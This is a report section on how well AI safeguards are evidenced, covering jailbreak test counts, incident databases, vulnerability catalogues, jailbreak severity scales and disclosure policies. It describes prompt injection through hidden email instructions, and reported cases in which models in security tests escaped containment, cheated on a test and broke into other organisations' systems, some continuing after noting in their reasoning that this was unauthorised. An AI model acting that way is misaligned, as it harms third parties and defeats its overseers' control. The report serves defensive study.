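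For Anthropic and OpenAI, the comparison shows stability at best. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the count cannot go below zero, it could not have shown an improvement in safeguards, and it might not have shown a moderate decline either. For example, an attack that worked on 10% of requests against the old model and 60% against the new one would not count as universal on either.

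SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.7. The security vendor F5 ranks it third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31. F5 measures how easily common attacks can get a model to produce harmful or policy-violating output, a broader category than the help with weapons and cyberattacks that FAR.AI tested for. SpaceXAI may have fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but only a rerun of FAR.AI's attacks would show whether it did.

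Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, an earlier report on 15 models, sensibly proposes dealing with such changes by publishing the ASR for each family of attacks with every new model, and making deployment depend on whether results have worsened for the most important attack procedures and types of content. Under this rule, Grok 4.5's improvement in biology could not make up for a decline elsewhere.

A bypass that is already public can also work on a new model. When FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test*, an older bypass worked without modification. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding a filter to its service that covers every customer. DeepSeek cannot do that for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so each deployer of a copy must add its own safeguard or accept the risk.

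## What AI incident databases record and leave out

Several public databases list AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A deployer choosing a safeguard can use them to learn what has already gone wrong elsewhere, in addition to what tests show an attacker could do. An entry can show that a system failed at least once, but it rarely records which safeguards were running, what the company changed afterwards or whether the change worked.

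### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to send in news articles, legal filings and other documents, which human editors sort into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated. Language models sort clusters of related articles from a news service into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant material. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers controversies as well as incidents, such as a company training an image generator on a competitor's pictures.

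| Database | What counts as an incident | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
| AIM | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of a list of harms | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 905 entries in May 2024 |

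The figures for the AIID and AIM come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and those for AIAAIC come from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). All three databases have grown since. The OECD's own listing had about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, and the AIID's numbering has reached at least 1700. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC combined, so AIAAIC must have more than 1,100 that the AIID lacks.

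Combining the databases is difficult because their records have different structures. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC shared only six fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC had fields for country, sector and technology that the AIID's basic records lacked, while the AIID recorded the people or organisations harmed.

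The databases also divide events differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three intrusions by its models into other organisations' computers. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists these as three incidents. The OECD's monitor covered all three in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and a month later added a second entry about the same events, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can become a new entry.

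### Safeguards that work leave no record

All three databases depend heavily on the press. Mengesha and colleagues point out that before an event can appear in one of them, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident.

The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed it until Anthropic searched its own test records in July. By the end of that month, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, or had kept the results to itself, all three incidents would probably be missing from the databases.

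Companies rarely disclose AI incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) there. Companies may have acknowledged other incidents elsewhere, as Anthropic did on its website.

The researchers also warn that relying on media coverage gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. This is weak evidence of bias on its own, because these companies have so many users and the study could match only companies that file with the US regulator. But as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene, and most of its main sources were American or British news outlets.

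AI incident databases contain cases in which safeguards failed or were absent, but almost none in which they worked, which is the most important omission for anyone judging safeguards. When a filter blocks a request for malware, for example, nothing happens that a journalist could report.

### Ten incidents against two

Suppose a database lists ten incidents for Developer A and two for Developer B. These counts alone do not show that Developer B has better safeguards. The table adds invented figures that a real database would not have.

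| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 2 |
| Share of incidents that reach the database | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts to cause harm | 20,000 | 200 |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 10% |

Developer A has ten entries in the database and Developer B has two, but an attempt against Developer B's system is 100 times as likely to succeed. If the numbers of attempts were swapped and the incident counts stayed the same, the database would look identical, but Developer A's system would be the weaker one. Even success rates would not separate the effect of a safeguard from the model's own refusals.

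Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it states how many test runs the company reviewed. There were 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI disclosed a similar case that month, but its published summary gives no comparable total. Even if it did, the two rates would describe different models in different tests.

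Incidents can also become more common while a system becomes safer to use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating" and take it to suggest that existing safeguards are working.

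That may be right, but the fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's published tests of several of its models, not from incident records. The researchers applied those results to chatbots in general. The tests used especially challenging conversations, so the estimates of harmful responses are probably too high. When the researchers allowed for rough errors in their estimates, the "mitigating" pattern got a weight of only 59%.

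### What a minimum count can show

Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident counts are still useful as a lower bound on how many cases of a harm occurred. They also trust changes over time more than totals, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between periods.

A lower bound on incidents is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard never fails. It can't be used to rank developers, because two developers with 20 incidents each could have ten and two recorded. A fall in incidents after a developer adds a safeguard would be some evidence that the safeguard helped, but only if use and press attention had stayed about the same. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, so a before-and-after count for that product would be very weak evidence of a safeguard's effect.

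Even a minimum count needs careful cleaning, because the raw number of entries can be too high in one database and possibly far too low in another. For the question about self-harm, AIM had 77 matching entries from 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AIID had only 12 matching entries for the same year, but the researchers' software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Nearly all of those events came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

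### Causes and repairs

A deployer who wants to copy another company's repair first needs to know what fault the repair corrected. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident databases lack the information needed to identify it. An investigator needs logs of what the system received and did, documentation of the system and recent changes to it, and details of any tools it used. Companies hold most of this information and may not keep it for long. Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when the paper came out.

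Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. EchoLeak also has an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. But public information does not show whether the assistant failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A filter that labels suspicious text for the model might help in the first case but not in the second. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need logs and details of the patch to judge whether it was adequate.

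None of the three databases appears to have a standard field for repairs or their results. The OECD's entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and categories for the principles at stake, the industry, the affected parties, the type of harm and the system's task. Agarwal and Nene's list of AIAAIC's fields includes issues and harms but no field for what the company did next.

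The AI Incident Database (AIID) marks an incident "Responded" when it has an official public statement from a company that allegedly developed or deployed the system, according to its *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*. Such a statement usually explains what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do to put things right and prevent a recurrence. The hope is that these statements will help build "a knowledge base of AI safety best practices".

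These statements can be very informative, but each company writes them in its own words, so a researcher cannot search the AIID for every incident after which a developer added an output filter, or count how many of those problems came back.

### The intrusions of July 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show how much the databases leave out even when companies publish a lot. Both companies were testing how well their models could break into computer systems, and some of the models got into real systems belonging to other organisations. OpenAI's models were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers.

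The table compares the databases with the companies' main published accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and two statements by Anthropic, the later of which is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| | OpenAI's account | Anthropic's accounts | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Models used unknown software weaknesses to leave a closed test environment; training had reinforced cheating | An outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, while the prompt told models it had none | A short summary mentioning a vulnerability (OpenAI) or a misconfiguration (Anthropic) |
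| Safeguards missing during the tests | The usual system prompt, classifiers and monitoring of the model's reasoning | The usual classifiers and misuse monitoring | No field |
| Repairs | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring, new training, clearer rules for stopping a test | A classifier that stops escape attempts, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | Links to company statements (AIID); one general sentence about Anthropic (AIM) |
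| Checks on repairs | Tests of safeguards on the behaviour seen in the incident | A search of other test records | No field |

The summaries make the cases look more alike than they were. The OECD's first entry on Anthropic mentions the misconfiguration but also refers to AI systems "escaping test environments", although Anthropic's models had reached the internet through an open connection. The difference matters because a fix for one case might not work in the other. Anthropic now wants testers to instruct a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction might have prevented Anthropic's intrusions, but it seems less likely to have stopped OpenAI's models, some of which carried on after writing in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised.

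OpenAI's account also describes a repair that failed. In early July, after the models had caused an outage, the company removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the internal service the models had misused and restarted the tests. By 8 July the models had regained internet access, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Another developer would want to know about this failure before relying on a similar repair, but neither the timeline in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) nor the OECD's summary includes it.

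The evidence for the later repairs is more encouraging, though limited. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result may be weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

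Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own test environment. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but this did not compromise any outside systems. The search helps show how common the problem was, but it does not measure how well the new classifier works. Anthropic also states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the intrusions, but gives no test result to support this.

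A full record of repairs would also have to include those made by the victims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced credentials, tightened controls on its computing clusters and set up faster alerts. Someone studying what worked would have to reconstruct the case from statements by several companies, each written for a different purpose.

The AI Incident Database is more useful for finding connections between incidents. Its entries on Anthropic name the testing partner, Irregular, as one of the deployers. It also has a later entry about a Meta model that gained unintended internet access in a test with Irregular, and another about a Google model in similar circumstances. The entries suggest that part of the problem lay in how the companies and their shared contractor set up the tests, which adding a safeguard to any one model would not fix.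 A reader who compared only the developers might miss this and suspect that their models shared a weakness.

Disclosure also affects the counts. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its own case, and the AIID has since added an intrusion by an earlier Claude model in January 2026. Anthropic has at least four entries of this kind, partly because it looked for them, while a developer that never searched its records could have none.

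### What companies must tell regulators

Companies know far more about their incidents than journalists do, so mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported that even after the July disclosures, many members of Congress wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for more information.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving two groups of systems. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in certain medical or hiring decisions, must report to national authorities, investigate the incident and take corrective action. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report the facts and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these developers also called for a "root cause analysis", although Ezell and colleagues note that the EU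 had not explained how to carry one out.

Deployers elsewhere will not normally see incident reports on high-risk systems because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, these go to the authorities and not to the public. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports reach different parts of the EU system and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. They also criticise the definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious.

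California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is narrower. It applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report need not mention repairs. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although the office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow and also does not require public disclosure.

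If the hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, its engineers could not use either system to look up what other deployers had tried after a similar incident. An EU regulator might be able to, but only for incidents that companies had reported to its own office.

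## Vulnerability databases, severity ratings and disclosure policies

Security researchers catalogue weaknesses in ordinary software whether or not anyone has exploited them. Their records usually include fixes, so an administrator can look up a flaw and find which version of a program fixes it. AI incident databases mostly leave fixes out. Deployers would like to look up jailbreaks in the same way, but software vulnerability records are based on the assumption that a flaw is either present in a product or gone from it.

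### Identifiers, scores and patches

The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell, is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to log a particular piece of text. The CVE record lists the affected versions of Log4j, so an administrator can check a version number to tell whether a server is at risk.

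The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, part of the score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit, for instance whether the attacker needs an account. The rest reflects the damage to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), which roughly means whether the attacker can read data, alter it or stop the service. The scorer gives each of these a value of 0, 0.22 or 0.56, and the formula combines them as

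1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

Log4Shell has the top CVSS values for confidentiality, integrity and availability impact, so its combined impact value is about 0.91. It is also easy to exploit over the internet, and its overall score is 10. A flaw with 0 for all three impacts has an overall score of 0, however easy it is to exploit.

The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, released version 2.15.0 to fix the vulnerability, but researchers found that attacks still worked in some configurations. The remaining flaw received its own identifier, and Apache fixed it in version 2.16.0. Software repairs can fail too, but researchers could demonstrate this failure by attacking a numbered version that anyone could download.

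### Where jailbreaks do not fit

If a jailbroken chatbot gives weapons instructions to the person who asked for them, it leaks no data, alters none and keeps running. *C*, *I* and *A* are therefore arguably all 0, which makes the CVSS score 0. Even if the broken safety rules counted as a loss of integrity, the score would not reflect how dangerous the instructions were. It would also barely reflect how often the jailbreak works, because CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity only as low or high.

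A list of affected versions is not much help to a deployer choosing between models, who would want to know how often an attack succeeds on each one. Zou and colleagues' suffixes often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but hardly ever on Claude, yet the list would include all three. A system can also become more or less vulnerable while its model keeps the same name. For example, Anthropic warns that the classifiers around Fable 5 might change in response to feedback or to how they behave in real use.

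Repairs are harder to record as well. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts and a new filter reduces this to 3%, an attacker needs about 23 independent attempts for an even chance of success, up from two. That is an improvement, but neither "fixed" nor "not fixed" describes it. To confirm with 95% confidence that a repair has brought the rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success, and has to start again if the developer changes the filter in the meantime.

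### What the AI catalogues record

CVE works reasonably well for an AI product when the flaw leads to an ordinary security breach. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, qualified because an attacker could get another person's confidential data. Its CVE record identifies the product and the type of flaw, but not how the model or any filters responded to the attack. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft could fix the flaw itself, and customers had no version number to check.

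The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a community project, also accepts flaws such as bias and poor performance. Its reports list the developer and the affected model or dataset, and can include a measured result. They have no standard field for the safeguards that were running or for a second measurement after a fix.

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry on jailbreaks describes the technique in general, and separate case studies cover attacks on particular systems. ATLAS also links each technique to recommended safeguards, which makes it the most useful of these catalogues for someone looking for a fix. But it lists only types of safeguard and doesn't give attack success rates with and without them, so a deployer cannot tell from ATLAS whether a safeguard that helped one model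 is likely to help another.

Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, which draws on published research, listed 959 findings and 1,077 evaluated models on 21 July 2026. Each finding is listed with a description, the title of the source paper and the models it "affects". One entry covers an attack that rewrites harmful requests, and the affected models include Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. The list doesn't show which safeguards were in place or any results after a fix.

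The 959 findings include ways to slow a model down and to remove watermarks from its text, so not all of them are jailbreaks. Promptfoo lists only the models that each source paper explicitly tested. A model may therefore be missing from an entry because nobody tried the attack on it, and a model with many entries may just be popular with researchers.

| Catalogue | Models tested | Safeguards in place | Result after repair |
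|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Usually the product and its versions | No standard field | Often a fixed version, but no success rate |
| AVID | Yes | No standard field | No standard field |
| ATLAS | In case studies | Recommends types of safeguard | No standard field |
| Promptfoo (list of findings) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

A deployer can use a catalogue entry to choose which attacks to try, but has to read the original paper or run the test to find out what effect a safeguard has.

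### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

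"Scope" could mean the number of harmful tasks a jailbreak makes possible or the number of models it works on. The choice matters because a jailbreak that gets one model to help with 50 kinds of attack is a serious problem for one developer, while one that works on ten developers' models requires ten repairs.

Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, counts tasks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to write it. It has four axes:

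- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is always CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for example if the developer has no repair available in the near term. The difficulty of repair therefore affects the rating only through the assessor's judgement.

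In a hypothetical case, someone discovers that a particular role-play gets Model A to find a famous flaw in an old program, and posts the role-play online. The role-play is easy to find and use, and it works just as well on models from four other developers. But every ordinary security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of how many developers' models it works on.

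Now suppose the role-play gets Model A to find serious flaws that no other model or tool can find. The capability gain is high, and the assessor continues with the other axes. The role-play would get the full score for discoverability because it is public, but zero for breadth if it worked on only one vulnerability.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that the rating also depends on the date. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because attackers can find the flaw with scanners instead.

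This way of measuring capability gain makes sense for one model at a time, but it could underrate a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. If the same role-play made five equally capable models find a new kind of flaw, an assessor rating any one of them might treat the other four as tools the attacker already has. Each developer could then conclude that its model adds little, although the five together add a lot. Assessors could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

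0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, includes a "blast radius" in the severity score described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A jailbreak counts as more severe if it works on more models and more vendors' products. 0DIN uses this framework to score hundreds of submissions a month.

A count of affected models helps decide whom to warn, but it depends on how many models someone has tested. A jailbreak that worked on two of two models could easily be more widespread than one that worked on five of 20. The count also has the same problem as Promptfoo's list unless it comes with a success rate for each model.

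### What vendors accept and exclude

A severity rating is useful only if the company receives the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from lists by the research firm Gartner. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, about 40% paid for valid reports through a bug-bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address or similar channel.

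Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and only three companies accepted reports of them. The table compares jailbreaks with other flaws that the policies mentioned.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or stealing its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
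| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies therefore tend to accept AI flaws that resemble ordinary security breaches. Their reasons for excluding others reflect the ways jailbreaks do not fit a system designed for software vulnerabilities. Eight companies excluded AI flaws without a demonstrable impact, and five excluded those that a researcher could not reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be infeasible. OpenAI considered model behaviour problems unsuitable for a bounty programme because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

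These are fair reasons for not treating a jailbreak exactly like a software bug, but weaker reasons for having no proper way to report one. A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions technically affects only the user's own session, but it endangers other people. Developers can also reduce a jailbreak's success rate without eliminating it, as many of the safeguards in earlier sections did.

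A policy that does not mention AI may still cover some AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI, but the company patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also found 49 companies whose policies did not mention AI but whose bug-bounty platforms had added categories for it. The three acceptances therefore include only explicit promises, and other companies may accept jailbreak reports without having promised to.

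Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AI Incident Database's entries involving the companies in the study, but only 5% of those companies accepted reports about such content. This mismatch may arise partly because misinformation attracts more press coverage than a security flaw that a company quietly fixes.

The study covers policies up to August 2025. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their vulnerability programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was automated. (Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers,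 so both writers have first-hand experience of the problem and some interest in how developers solve it.)

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer under such an agreement may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

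When companies build products on someone else's model, reports of jailbreaks may not reach the model's developer. If a patient finds a jailbreak in a hospital's chatbot, the hospital may be able to change the system prompt or add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the hospital repairs only its own chatbot, other deployers of the same model will not learn about the weakness. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using someone else's model either forward reports to the developer or disclose which models they use and where to report problems.

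### Warning several developers at once

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more general system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes that give researchers legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might concern. The paper argues that the shared infrastructure is urgent partly because jailbreaks can transfer between different companies' systems.

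Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them against one standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The researcher would keep the details private for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, and would release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them.

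The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated software repairs between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. This gives researchers a reporting channel that no single developer controls, but developers still have to choose to respond.

Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That is a good argument for sending developers the examples, but Nasr and colleagues found that a safeguard that blocks known attacks may still fail against attacks tailored to it.

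Legal risk may also make companies reluctant to take part. A written warning about a jailbreak could help a plaintiff prove that the developer was negligent, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge it. A clearinghouse that recorded when it warned each developer would make reports harder to ignore, but it would also discourage companies from joining unless the law required them to or protected those that acted promptly.

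A waiting period before publication works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software, where researchers can publish once users have had time to install a patch. One developer might block nearly all attempts at a jailbreak within a week while another only halves its success rate, and nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the full prompt might therefore be unsafe even after a long wait. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work only at a high level, which reduces the danger but makes it harder for outsiders to check a repair.

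Someone also has to find out which developers' models a jailbreak works on. Testing it on every major model could violate the developers' usage policies, which often prohibit attempts to obtain harmful output, so a clearinghouse would need the developers' permission. It could instead send the jailbreak to each developer and ask for the result, but then the companies would again be evaluating their own models. If the clearinghouse ran the tests itself, it would need to repeat them after each repair, with the same prompts and number of attempts, to show whether the success rate had fallen.

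## Whether developers should share records of which safeguards worked

Suppose a clearinghouse warns five developers about the same jailbreak. One of them has already tried a filter that failed, but the other four don't know this and may spend weeks building the same filter. The first developer could spare them that work by sharing a safeguard outcome record, a structured note of the safeguard, the system it was applied to, the attacks it was used against, and the result.

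Sharing records of which safeguards worked is different from sharing attacks or incidents. Sharing an attack means passing on the jailbreak so that others can test for it, and sharing an incident means telling others that a system caused harm or nearly did. Leading developers already have an arrangement for sharing attacks, and an industry group has proposed one for incidents. None of the organisations behind these arrangements has documented any regular sharing of safeguard results.

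### What developers share now

Developers share information about attacks mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed severity ratings for jailbreaks. Its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what the agreement covers: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as information about likely attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive to improve their safeguards, but the list does not include how well the improved safeguards worked.

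The Frontier Model Forum's earlier progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, comes closest to describing outcome sharing. It reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A protocol could come with test results, but the update doesn't name any protocols or give any results. Members may well be comparing outcomes in private, but then nobody outside the group can learn from them.

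As of May 2026, the group's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not a member, although it might have the most to learn because its Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum plans to include other leading developers. It limits sharing to large-scale risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so even if the hospital from the opening example could join, it would learn nothing about safeguards for conversations about self-harm.

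The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. Organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially. The exchange would warn anyone affected, look for controls that keep failing, and publish reusable tests and detection rules where appropriate.

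Members would send a first confidential report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). That update could serve as an outcome record if it had to include a test before and after the repair. But members would only have to report incidents in which an AI system gets into someone else's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects a problem. It seems they would not have to report a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text.

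The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, but they did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). SAFE would therefore have started without two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations' computers.

Those three companies have also been working together in a separate collaboration. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that it had been going on for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared it with the way airlines and aircraft makers cooperate on safety. Kitson does not specify what the companies exchange, so the article is not evidence that they share outcomes.

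Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is patterned on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that it would work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments, and that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round of evaluations. The reported functions do not include sharing safeguard results, but a common testing standard would make those results easier to compare if developers later decided to share them.

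### An invented outcome record

The invented record below describes a test of a self-reminder. The last column explains why a reader at another company would need each field.

| Field | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Self-reminder, version 2, full text attached | Another developer may test different wording under the same name |
| Model and version | Model C, version 2.1 | Readers may apply the result to version 2.2, which may respond differently |
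| Configuration | Low reasoning effort, no tools, 600-word product prompt, filters off | Readers can't tell whether the reminder or something else stopped the attacks |
| Undefended rate, then rate with the safeguard | 90 of 300 requests (30%), then 27 of 300 (9%) | A final rate of 9% could be a large improvement or none |
| Attack set | 60 requests for each of five kinds of attack, with results for each kind | A safeguard that stops only role-play may look as if it stops everything |
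| Fixed or adaptive testing | The rates above are for fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks: 34 of 50 without the reminder, 21 of 50 with it | Readers may expect 9% to hold against a determined attacker |
| Judge | A named language model; people checked 100 replies from each run | The drop may come from the judge misreading a new style of reply |
| Number of trials | One attempt per request for fixed attacks, up to 20 for adaptive ones | Readers can't separate a real effect from chance, or compare the rate with one from a test that allowed 100 attempts |
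| Over-refusal | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused: 20 of 250, then 45 of 250 | A model that refuses everything looks perfect |
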